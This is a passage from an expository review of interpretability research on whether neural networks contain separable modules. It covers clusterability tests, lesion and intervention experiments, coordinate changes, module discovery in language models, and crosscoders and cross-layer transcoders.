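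The table gives averages over ten networks per row, with the n-cut converted to the share of link strength that leaves a cluster.

| Images | Dropout | Trained | Shuffled | Networks with a lower n-cut than all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | no | 50% | 51% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST (digits) | yes | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | no | 47% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | yes | 43% | 50% | 10 of 10 |
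| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | no | 52% | 50% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | yes | 46% | 50% | 9 of 10 |

The test can detect very small differences. Seven of the ten MNIST networks without dropout had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, but shuffling raised the average share of link strength leading outside a cluster only from 50% to 51%. In networks with fresh random weights, the share is about 58% to 61%. The researchers conceded that the trained networks are "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Nearly half of a cluster's link strength leads elsewhere, which matters more than statistical significance to somebody who wants to explain the cluster on its own.

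Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout had a *higher* n-cut than all their copies. Dropout lowered the n-cut on all three sets of images. Lange and colleagues later found a similar effect using a different score and similarity measures instead of weights.

A network can also pass this test on a task without meaningful parts. The group trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. Without dropout, the networks memorised the labels, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for Fashion-MNIST without dropout. Networks trained on 60,000 noise images, too many to memorise, were no easier to divide than their shuffled copies. Clusters therefore seem to develop as a network learns, even when it only memorises arbitrary labels. In that case, no description of a cluster in terms of visual concepts could be correct.

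Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, extended the work to 12 clusters and to convolutional networks. A node in these networks is a channel, a set of units that look for the same pattern at every position in the image. The results were mixed:

- In small convolutional networks, pruning did not lower the n-cut relative to shuffled copies.
- A medium-sized network for CIFAR-10 usually passed the test only after training with dropout and pruning.
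- Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies.

The number of clusters also matters. Fully connected networks gave similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 clusters, but none passed with two.

In another experiment, each image showed two digits side by side. Some networks had to give the last digit of the sum, so a separate group of units could read each half. Others saw two examples of the same digit and had to name it. The networks that added the digits differed more from their shuffled copies, as one would expect if they processed the halves separately, but their absolute n-cut was no lower.

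A very low n-cut can be a warning that a few small groups of units have lost almost all their links to the rest of the network. This sometimes brought the n-cut close to zero when Filan and colleagues trained with a penalty on squared weights. They retrained these networks until the problem disappeared.

Watanabe's profiles would need a different null model, such as profiles from untrained networks of the same design. This would be a fairer comparison than shuffling each correlation among the units and checking whether the resulting tree is higher. Almost any network would pass the shuffling test, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between a unit's correlations with neighbouring pixels.

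### Removing a cluster

Even clearly separated groups of units need not have separate functions. In *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, Béna and Goodman found that a modular structure generally guarantees specialised functions in artificial networks only when the modularity is extreme.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested the functions of clusters by removing them. They clustered image networks by either weights or correlations between activations, and either across the whole network or one layer at a time. To remove ("lesion") a cluster, they set all the weights into and out of it to zero, then measured how far accuracy fell on test images.

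Removing any large group of units does damage, and some layers are more sensitive than others. For each cluster, the researchers therefore also removed 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They ranked the cluster among these 20 groups and converted its rank $r$ into a percentile $p=(r-0.5)/20$, with rank 1 for the greatest fall in accuracy. They combined the percentiles of all $n$ clusters in a network into a Fisher statistic:

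$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

If the clusters are no more important than random groups, $F$ averages about 0.98. The logarithm gives the most important clusters much more weight. A cluster ranked first contributes 3.69 and one ranked last contributes 0.03, so a network with half its clusters ranked first and half ranked last has an $F$ of 1.86. A high value therefore shows that unusually many clusters are important, but the typical cluster may not be.

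Hod and colleagues described the typical cluster by averaging an effect measure, $2x/(x+\mu)$, over clusters, where $x$ is the fall in accuracy for the cluster and $\mu$ is the average fall for its random groups. The measure is 1 if the two falls are equal and 0.67 if the cluster's fall is half the average for its random groups. The table shows the results for clusters formed from weights across the whole network.

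| Network | Fisher statistic | Effect measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 |

In the lesion tests, the Fisher statistic was above 0.98 for all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, so the clusterings picked out some unusually important groups. But in three of the five networks in the table, lesioning a cluster had a smaller effect on average than lesioning a random group, so an analyst cannot assume that a given cluster from such a network matters.

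Hod and colleagues also looked for clusters that serve particular classes. For each lesion, they calculated the difference between the largest and smallest drops in class accuracy. On average, this difference was smaller for clusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations. Watanabe described clusters by the digits they correlate with, and these results are a reason not to assume that removing such a cluster would mainly affect those digits. However, Watanabe used different networks and a different clustering method, so the results may not apply to those clusters.

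The clusters did better in a test of whether their units respond to similar things. For each group of units, Hod and colleagues generated one image to activate all the units as strongly as possible. Clusters usually reached stronger activation than random groups. This result is almost guaranteed for clusters formed from correlated activations, so it is better evidence for clusters formed from weights. Their average advantage was smaller, with an effect measure between 1.04 and 1.08 in the VGG-16 network.

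Hod and colleagues split every cluster that spanned several layers and lesioned only one layer's part at a time. A cluster that duplicates a function across layers, like the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, could therefore look unimportant.

### Replacing one answer with another

Lesioning a cluster can show that a network needs it, but a fall in accuracy reveals little about the cluster's role. A more demanding test uses the cluster's label to predict a specific new answer. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) did this for supernodes in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. These supernodes are clusters of learned features rather than neurons.

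To form the supernodes, Birardi and Paulo start with the features that influence the model's answer to one prompt. For "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", there are 1,182. A language model writes four or five related prompts, such as a different sentence that mentions Texas, and the procedure records where each feature is most active. Fixed rules then assign features a role and a name. A feature that consistently peaks on the word "Texas" is named "Texas". A feature in a later layer that peaks on small words such as "is" just before "capital" is named "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode. In this example, 458 features ended up in eight supernodes.

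The test is whether changing the features' activity replaces one answer with another. For a question about Fort Wayne, Indiana, it suppresses the features labelled as Indiana and its capital and amplifies those labelled as Minnesota and its capital. If the labels are right, the answer should change from Indianapolis to Saint Paul, and it did.

Birardi and Paulo used two controls. In the first, they intervened on random features from outside the named supernodes, with the same number of features in each layer as the supernodes. In the second, they ignored the labels and took the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. The second control is more important because changing any influential part of a model can change its answer.

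| Questions | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state that contains a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The equally influential features produced the intended answer in only 4.2% of the pairs for capitals and 4.4% for books, which rules out influence alone as the explanation in both cases. In a smaller comparison with Dallas as the target, the automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 of 49 other states, and human-labelled supernodes succeeded for 38.

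In three of the four domains, the random features weakened the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they didn't lead the model to the new answer. A test that measured only how much the original answer weakened would have ranked the random groups above the labelled ones in those domains.

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes and, if the default strength failed, searched for one that worked. This inflates the success rates, since the 72.8% counts every pair for which at least one setting worked. But they searched over strengths for the controls too, so the search is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The amplified features can also include ones that directly promote the new answer, such as "Say (Austin)". If amplifying them makes the model say "Austin", that confirms their label but doesn't show that the model normally gets from Dallas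 to Texas to Austin.

The test also has no baseline that groups the same features differently, as Birardi and Paulo acknowledge. It therefore shows that the labels identify relevant features, but not that the boundaries between the supernodes are in the right places. Birardi and Paulo also acknowledge that they tested only one model on one type of factual question.

### Are units the right coordinates?

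A real cluster should also reappear when one retrains the network. Comparing two training runs unit by unit doesn't work, because two units in the same layer can swap places, along with their links, without changing what the network computes. Unit 5 in one run may correspond to unit 12 in the next, or to no single unit. One has to compare clusters by the inputs they respond to or the outputs they affect. Watanabe's centroids would allow this, since they refer to the same inputs and outputs in every run, but each of the October 2018 experiments used only one trained network.

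Renumbering the units is the mildest change of coordinates. A more radical one replaces the units by mixtures of units. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent quantities, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. A network has two outputs, one equal to $a$ and one equal to $b$, and two linear hidden units:

$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a-b$$

The outputs are $(h_1+h_2)/2=a$ and $(h_1-h_2)/2=b$. Setting $h_1$ to zero changes them to $(a-b)/2$ and $(b-a)/2$, which are both wrong. Setting $h_2$ to zero also makes both outputs wrong, so ablating the units one at a time reveals no separate parts in the network.

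One can instead describe the layer by the sum and the difference of its units. Ablating the sum means subtracting $a$ from both units, which leaves $h_1=b$ and $h_2=-b$. The first output is then 0 and the second is still correct. Ablating the difference does the reverse. The two functions are separate, but each is spread over both units. Apart from a scaling factor, the sum and the difference are a rotation of the original coordinates.

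Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such hidden modules in trained networks. They tried three kinds of transformation: regrouping whole units, rotating the coordinates (an orthogonal transformation), and applying any reversible linear map with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others. For each kind, they trained the transformation to put what the network needs for task A in one block of new coordinates and what it needs for task B in another. The remaining coordinates went into a third block.

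The test is a double dissociation, a standard neuroscientists use for brain injuries. Ablating block A must harm task A but not task B, and ablating block B must do the opposite. Saha and colleagues applied this test to recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed each step's activations into the next. They had trained the networks on 11 simple tasks and compared two of them, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Higher scores in the table mean a clearer dissociation. Tanh is an S-shaped activation curve, and softplus is a smooth version of ReLU.

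| Coordinates | Tanh network | Softplus network |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Rotated | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Any permitted linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the tanh network, the best regrouping found for whole units scored only 0.08. The modules appeared only after a change of coordinates, whereas in the softplus network they were already visible in single units. The score of 0.70 also shows that the search is imperfect, because every rotation is a permitted linear map, so the best linear map should fit at least as well as the best rotation.

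The evidence for larger models is weaker. Saha and colleagues tried to split the coordinates of Swin-Base, an image model, into one block for content, such as objects and layout, and another for artistic style. They then looked up each image's nearest neighbours in both blocks. After a general linear map, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The factor was 7.2 after a rotation and 1.1 after regrouping units. They found a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in language models. They describe these results as ablations in their abstract, but they measured only retrieval, and they list tests of the models' behaviour as a next step.

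Every method that clusters raw units, including Watanabe's tree and Filan's graph, can find only modules that line up with units. If such a method finds none, the network may still have modules in other coordinates.

Ward's method can produce a misleading cluster. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the correlations with the inputs $a$ and $b$ and the two outputs are (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71) for the first unit and (0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71) for the second. If Ward's method merges them, the centroid is (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), as if the cluster depended only on $a$. If the signs of the second profile were flipped, the centroid would be (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71), as if the cluster depended only on $b$. Sign alignment can't determine which signs to use, because the similarity of the two profiles is zero.

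Changing coordinates does not replace clustering. Saha and colleagues had to specify the two functions in advance, while an analyst usually clusters units to discover functions nobody has named. Their language-model experiments also used a layer's overall state, averaged over the words of a sentence, rather than the neurons of the MLP blocks. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinear curve, so there is more reason to expect functions to line up with those neurons, as one did with the six "an" neurons, than with the coordinates of the layer's state.

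### Training networks to have clearer modules

One can train a network to form modules instead of searching for them in a finished one. Filan and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with a penalty on high n-cut. In pruned networks, the share of link strength that leaves a cluster fell from 59% to 46%, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The number of networks that were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled copies rose from four out of ten to seven out of ten.

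In networks trained without pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 with no loss of accuracy. But the shuffled copies had an even lower n-cut, 8.14, which showed that the penalty had mainly changed the sizes of the weights rather than arranged them into clusters. Without this null model, the drop in n-cut would have looked like better clustering.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train small networks to move through simple grid worlds. They gave each unit a position on a plane and penalised longer links more heavily. During training, they also swapped the positions of units whenever this lowered the penalty. Units that depended on each other ended up close together, and most long links disappeared.

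At the penalty strength where modules emerged, the average return, which here equals the success rate, fell by 11.4% in a two-dimensional world with moving obstacles, by 12.5% in a three-dimensional world, and by only 0.8% when the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. Training took 17% longer on average, but the final networks had about 89% to 97% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

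Standard community detection still had trouble finding the modules, partly because inputs link to many units. Soligo and colleagues therefore set the inputs aside at first, then merged neighbouring modules as long as this made them more isolated or brought them closer to the groups formed by correlated activations.

The modules were tested by replacing all the parameters in one module with −50, which effectively disables it. In one network, this cut forward and backward moves by 83%, and in another it cut up and down moves by 95%. General damage would be unlikely to affect mainly one axis of movement, so these results are good evidence that the modules have different functions. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

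Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of 512 units into four competing modules in the main experiment of *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. For each image, only the module with the strongest activations passed its output on. Training rewarded a clear choice of module for each image and even use of the modules across images, but it did not specify which classes each module should handle.

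On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The choice of module also became more informative about the class, as the mutual information between them rose from 0.036 to 0.649. This measure is zero if the two are unrelated and at most 1.39 with four modules.

The ablation results are less clear. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, ablated one module at a time, and compared the fall in accuracy for that module's classes with the fall for all others.

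| Layer | Network | Own classes | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Competing modules | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 |
| Second | Ordinary | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 |
| Third | Competing modules | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.2 |
| Third | Ordinary | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the gap was almost as large in the ordinary network, where the modules are arbitrary blocks of units. Each class is assigned to the block that responds to it most strongly, so removing that block is likely to impair classification of that class more than removing another block would, even if the blocks are not specialised. Competition clearly widened the gap only in the third layer.

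Rossigneux and Haroun also checked whether separately trained networks divide the classes in similar ways. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a four-module network, 28.3% also shared one in an eight-module network, compared with 13.9% expected by chance. The figure would be about 48% if the modules were equal in size and the eight were exact subdivisions of the four. With a penalty that clusters the weights instead, the observed figure was 21.7%, slightly below the 23.7% expected by chance.

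## When does a cluster contain units from distant layers?

Whether a cluster can contain units from distant layers depends first on how the units are grouped. Lange and colleagues clustered each layer separately, as Watanabe and colleagues had done up to April 2018, so none of their clusters could span two layers.

Clustering by weights allows a cluster to span layers but favours chains through adjacent ones. In a plain layered network, units link only to the layers directly before and after their own. Suppose units p, q and r are in layers 1, 2 and 3. The links p–q and q–r each have a strength of 0.9, and each unit has another 0.2 of link strength leading elsewhere. If p and r form a cluster without q, all their link strength leads outside it, because they have no link to each other. Adding q lowers that share to 14%. Clustering for a low normalised cut therefore strongly favours including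 the connecting unit. Skip connections link distant layers directly, so this argument applies only to networks without them.

Methods that pool the profiles or activations of all units ignore depth. Watanabe's profiles from October 2018 do not include a unit's layer, so Ward's method merges units from the first and last layers as readily as units from neighbouring layers. ADAG also pools neurons from all layers.

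A cluster can contain units from two layers but leave out the units that connect them. Suppose one unit in the first layer equals $a$, two units in the second layer equal $a+b$ and $a-b$, and a unit in the third layer averages those two, which gives $a$ again. The units in layers 1 and 3 have identical profiles, so they merge first. The two units in layer 2 each have a correlation of only 0.71 with $a$ and stay out of the cluster at first, although the third layer receives all its information about $a$ through them.

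### Why units in different layers look alike

The simplest reason is that a later unit passes on an earlier unit's value. Suppose a late unit F always equals $2E+1$, where E is an early unit. Correlations ignore such changes of scale and offset, so E and F have the same profile and can be merged without penalty. (If F equalled $-2E+1$, sign alignment would make their profiles match.) But the network computes F from E, so the two units are different steps of a calculation.

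Units can also behave similarly without influencing each other. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input. Neurons in layers 10 and 25 can therefore respond to the same information from layer 3. Different layers can also compute the same thing independently, as the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B may do.

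Sometimes units look similar only because of the data. A neuron that responds to "Dallas" and one that responds to "Texas" will have matching profiles if every prompt contains both words. A prompt about Dallas, Georgia, would separate them.

The next table compares four small networks. In all of them, the input $x$ equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, E equals $x$, and F equals $2x+1$. They differ in whether F gets its value from E or directly from the input, and in which units feed into the output $y$. The numbers are the typical changes caused by replacing a unit's activation with its average.

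| Network | Change in F when E is ablated | Change in $y$ when E is ablated and F keeps its value | Change in $y$ when both are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay: $F=2E+1$, $y=F$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Relay with a skip connection: $F=2E+1$, $y=E+F$ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Separate computation: $F=2x+1$, $y=E+F$ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Common cause only: $F=2x+1$, $y=F$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every correlation in these networks equals 1, so E and F always have the profile (1, 1), and so does their centroid. The centroid therefore cannot show whether E and F perform the same function in two places, are steps in a sequence, or merely share a cause.

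Ablating the whole cluster does not show whether it contains a sequence either. The output changes by 2 both in the plain relay, where E affects the output, and in the network with only a common cause, where E has no effect. One has to ablate the early unit alone and see whether the late one changes. If it does, the cluster contains a sequence. Repeating the ablation while holding the late unit at its original values then shows whether the early unit also affects the output by another route, which in a larger network may run through units outside the cluster.

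Testing every pair in a cluster of thousands of units would take too long. A faster method is to ablate all the cluster's units in one layer at a time and record how the cluster's units in later layers respond. For a model with 36 layers, this takes 35 ablations per cluster.

### Modules in the Qwen2.5 models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided all the MLP neurons of three language models into modules, regardless of layer. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

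They sorted the neurons and the texts at the same time. Each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. For each neuron $u$ and text $s$, they averaged the absolute value of the neuron's activation over the words of the text. They then expressed the result as $A_{us}$, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average over all texts. If module $k$ has the neurons $U_k$ and the texts $S_k$, the objective for $K$ modules is the product of two scores:

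$$\xi=\frac{\sum_k\sum_{u\in U_k,\,s\in S_k}A_{us}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|},\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_k\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}},\qquad \mathcal L=\xi\cdot B$$

The activation score $\xi$ is high if neurons are unusually active on the texts in their own module. Maximising it alone can produce one very large module and many tiny ones, so Yu and colleagues multiply it by the balance score $B$, which is the harmonic mean of the module sizes. A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. Splitting ten neurons and ten texts evenly between two modules gives a balance score of 25. If one module has nine of each and the other has one of each, the score is about 2.

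Their algorithm, IterD, starts from a rough division, such as one from k-means. It goes through the neurons one at a time and moves each to the module that gives the highest objective, keeping the texts fixed. Then it does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. No move can lower the objective, but the algorithm can get stuck at a division that only several simultaneous moves would improve.

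Yu and colleagues formed the modules from 7,000 instructions and compared IterD with five standard clustering methods, which group neurons with similar activations. The table shows the results for five modules in the 3B model, with balance and objective in millions.

| Method | Activation score | Balance score | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterD | 0.533 | 106.8 | 56.9 |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.404 | 85.6 | 34.6 |
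| K-means | 0.466 | 60.1 | 28.0 |
| Mini-batch k-means | 0.490 | 54.9 | 26.9 |
| Ward's method | 0.439 | 36.6 | 16.1 |
| Spectral clustering | 0.001 | 7.7 | 0.0 |

IterD had the highest objective value in this and every other comparison. This is only weak evidence that its modules are more real, because none of the other methods is designed to maximise that objective, and IterD can start from a k-means division and improve it.

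Much of IterD's lead also comes from balance. Its activation score is 14% higher than that of k-means, and its balance score is 78% higher. The 3B model has about 396,000 MLP neurons, so five equal-sized modules would have a balance score of about 111 million. IterD reached 96% of that, but nothing suggests that a language model's functions are all about the same size.

Predicting the topic of a text is a more independent test. The texts came from seven categories, such as coding, mathematics and translation. A simple classifier predicted the category of 1,400 new texts using only the average activation of each module. With five IterD modules in the 3B model, it was right for 55.5% of the texts, compared with 50.7% for the best other method and 14% for guessing. With 20 modules, the figures were 81.4% and 78.9%. IterD's advantage is much smaller here than on its own objective. The comparison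 lacks a random division of the neurons, which would show how well any 20 averages predict the category.

The modules differ in how they spread over the layers. For ten modules in the 3B model, which has 36 layers, Yu and colleagues describe these patterns:

| Module | Where most of its neurons are |
|---|---|
| Information retrieval and direct queries | Sharp peak in layers 1 and 2 |
| Algorithmic programming | Peak in layer 23 |
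| Role-playing | Peak in layer 26 |
| Mathematics and physics | Peaks in layers 15 and 32 |
| Writing | Broadly across the middle layers |
| Translation and linguistics | Nearly even across all layers |
| One of the modules for languages other than English | Early and late layers, few in between |

Yu and colleagues conclude that simple functions depend on early layers and complex reasoning on later ones. They suggest that the last module has a gap because the model converts other languages into a form centred on English and later converts the result back. If so, the module contains the first and last steps of a sequence, and other modules contain the middle steps.

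That is plausible, but the activations fit other explanations equally well. The mathematics module has peaks 17 layers apart. Its later neurons might use the results of the earlier ones, repeat their computation, or respond to mathematical text for an unrelated reason. Yu and colleagues report no ablations of their modules. One could test the first possibility by ablating the module's neurons around layer 15 and checking whether those around layer 32 still respond to mathematics.

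The method also assigns every neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron takes part in several functions or none. Yu and colleagues adopted this rule as a simplification and treat the assigned module as the neuron's primary function. The rule also affects the layer counts. Each layer has about 11,000 neurons, so a peak for programming in layer 23 leaves fewer neurons in that layer for the other modules.

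A language model read the texts on which each module was most active and named the module, so the names describe inputs. When the number of modules rose from ten to 20, narrower modules replaced "Algorithmic Programming", including one for debugging and one for system programming. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of a hierarchy. But IterD solves the problem separately for each number of modules, so the smaller modules need not fit inside the larger ones as they would in a tree from Ward's method.

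Researchers can also use training to test such groups. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used community detection to group whole blocks of weights that serve similar skills in Llama 2 and two related models. To identify those skills, they removed weights to see which blocks mattered for which test datasets, and linked the datasets to the skills they require.

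The communities differed in their mix of skills, but when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills in the same way, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory, language or social cognition.

They then trained the models further on tasks that matched a community's skills, updating only the blocks in that community, only a random selection of the same size, or all the blocks. The weights changed most in the communities, but accuracy was not clearly better than with random blocks, and training all the blocks gave the highest accuracy. This counts against a strict division of labour between the communities, but it does not rule out specialised groups, because the best blocks to train for a skill need not be the blocks that already compute it.

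### Do features persist from layer to layer?

Many researchers study the same question with learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, where each feature is a direction in the layer's activation space. Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, which leaves open whether a feature in layer 5 is the same as one in layer 6.

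Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided this problem by training one autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small language models. Because the residual stream carries information from each layer to the next, they expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

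Researchers measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over the layers, using the variance of the layer number, and calculated the share of that variance that occurs within single tokens. Suppose a feature is active only in layer 2 for half the tokens and only in layer 10 for the rest. Its activity is widely spread over the data set but not for any one token, so the share is 0%. If it were equally active in every layer from 2 to 10 for every token, the share would be 100%.

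The measured share was only about 1% to 10%. Yet over 10 million tokens, the spread of a typical feature was between 54% and 88% of the spread over all features combined, so most features were not tied to one layer. The same feature usually appeared in different layers for different tokens. Clusters call for similar caution, because two units can look alike over a whole data set yet rarely be active at the same time.

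Other evidence suggests that features persist more. Balagansky and colleagues (2024), cited in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), paired each feature of one layer's autoencoder with a feature of another's and found that most features in the residual stream remain relatively unchanged across layers.

These results do not necessarily conflict. Features can match in two autoencoders without being active for the same token. A feature may also change direction from one layer to the next, and a shared autoencoder will then register it as a different feature. Lawson and colleagues found that neighbouring layers have similar activations, more so in larger models, but they still considered this drift a significant obstacle. When they converted the activations of all layers to more similar coordinates, activity for a single token spread over more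 layers, but the overall pattern remained the same.

### One feature for several layers

A crosscoder allows the direction to change. This is a sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once and approximates all of them with the same features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from the AI company Anthropic, define it as

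$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\,a^l+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^l=W^l_{\text{dec}}\,f+b^l_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a^l$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $\hat a^l$ is its approximation, and $f$ lists the activations of the features. For each token, a feature has one activation for all layers but a separate direction in each layer. Two patterns in different layers therefore count as the same feature if they are active on the same data, whatever their directions. In Lawson and colleagues' autoencoder, the two patterns would need to have the same direction.

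In the relay example, a crosscoder can represent both units by one feature, $f=x+1$, since $E=f-1$ and $F=2f-1$. A cluster keeps both units and their activations, and its centroid is only a summary that the analyst calculates afterwards. One can therefore ablate E and see whether F changes. The crosscoder feature has a single activation and is the same for all four networks in the earlier table, so one has to return to the original network to run this test.

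A crosscoder feature also differs from a cluster in that it belongs to a second network that only approximates the original. A neuron can contribute to many features, whereas most clustering methods put it in one cluster. The grouping also happens during the crosscoder's training, not afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues note that training an autoencoder for each layer and then clustering features with similar activations could in theory give the same result. They expect this to be difficult in practice, partly because autoencoder training has a random element.

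A crosscoder can give a simpler description of a model than separate autoencoders for each layer. In one hypothetical example, two features persist through five layers, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present in the last three. Separate autoencoders would find 13 features, with many connections between copies of the same feature, while an ideal crosscoder would find three.

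In an 18-layer model, most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and weakened, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Their directions drifted substantially across layers, though less than expected by chance. Lindsey and colleagues warn that gradual growth does not prove that several layers build a feature together, because one layer may produce it and the next may only amplify it.

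Later work casts doubt on whether these features depend on many layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four small language models. They set the crosscoder's input from each layer to zero in turn and recorded the relative change in a feature's activation. Their score, functional coherence, is the sum of the eight changes divided by the largest. It is 1 if the feature depends on one layer and 8 if it depends on all layers equally. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing any other changes it by 10%, the score is about 1.9.

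The average for standard crosscoders was about 2. A similar score based on the size of the output weights was above 7, which would suggest that the features cover nearly all eight layers. In the relay example, the crosscoder has to write to the layers of both E and F but can calculate $f$ from either one alone, so the two scores can differ. A low score therefore reflects which layers the crosscoder reads, and the other layers may still contain the information.

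Demou and colleagues modified the crosscoder so that layers shared parts of their weights, and randomly hid layers during training to discourage reliance on a single layer. Together, these changes roughly doubled functional coherence. High-scoring features responded to groups of words with related meanings, such as US states and cities (6.9), while low-scoring features responded to surface patterns such as digits (1.0). For Gemma 2 2B, the modified crosscoder had 3,319 features that a separate language model classified as having a clear meaning, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder.

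One would expect hiding layers to raise coherence, so the count of meaningful features is more informative. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not always reliable and that they trained each version only once, so the count has weaknesses too. Features that depended on more layers were also not better at every task. In tests of how well single features identify a text's category, the version that shared weights but did not hide layers scored highest, although its functional coherence was no higher than that of a standard crosscoder.

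All these crosscoders are acausal, meaning that they predict the same layers they read (*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, 2026). Their approximation of an early layer may therefore use information from a later one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes acausal crosscoders as useful for studying relationships between features after the fact. To follow a computation from one layer to the next, researchers use causal crosscoders, which predict each layer only from that layer and earlier ones.

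### Skipped steps

The most widely used causal version is the cross-layer transcoder. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with features that each read the input of one block and help to predict the output of that block and all later ones. If $a^{l'}$ lists the activations of the features that read layer $l'$, the predicted output of the block in layer $l$ is

$$\hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}\,a^{l'}$$

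Grouping units from distant layers suits a function that several layers compute together, because one feature can stand for all their contributions. But it can also hide a sequence of steps. The evidence comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 ICML conference paper with a longer version on the forum LessWrong.

The researchers built a small network whose workings they knew. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and its output should be 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four units:

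$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Either $e$ or $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and either $g$ or $h$ equals 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single unit, $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The second layer therefore depends on the outputs of the first.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four of them responded to the four inputs whose answer is 1, and wrote that answer directly into the prediction for the second layer. In the transcoder, the inputs determine the intermediate results and the answer separately, whereas the real network computes the answer from the intermediate results and fails when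 the connection between the layers is cut.

Training penalises active features, so it favours this shortcut. An early-layer feature that is already active can write to later layers with little or no added penalty, whereas activating a new feature in a later layer adds more.

Perfect predictions on 16 cases don't show that the shortcut is harmless, because there is no reason to expect a lookup table that fits those cases to be right for others. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the network also accepts inputs other than 1 and −1, and suggested testing whether the transcoder still matches it on those.

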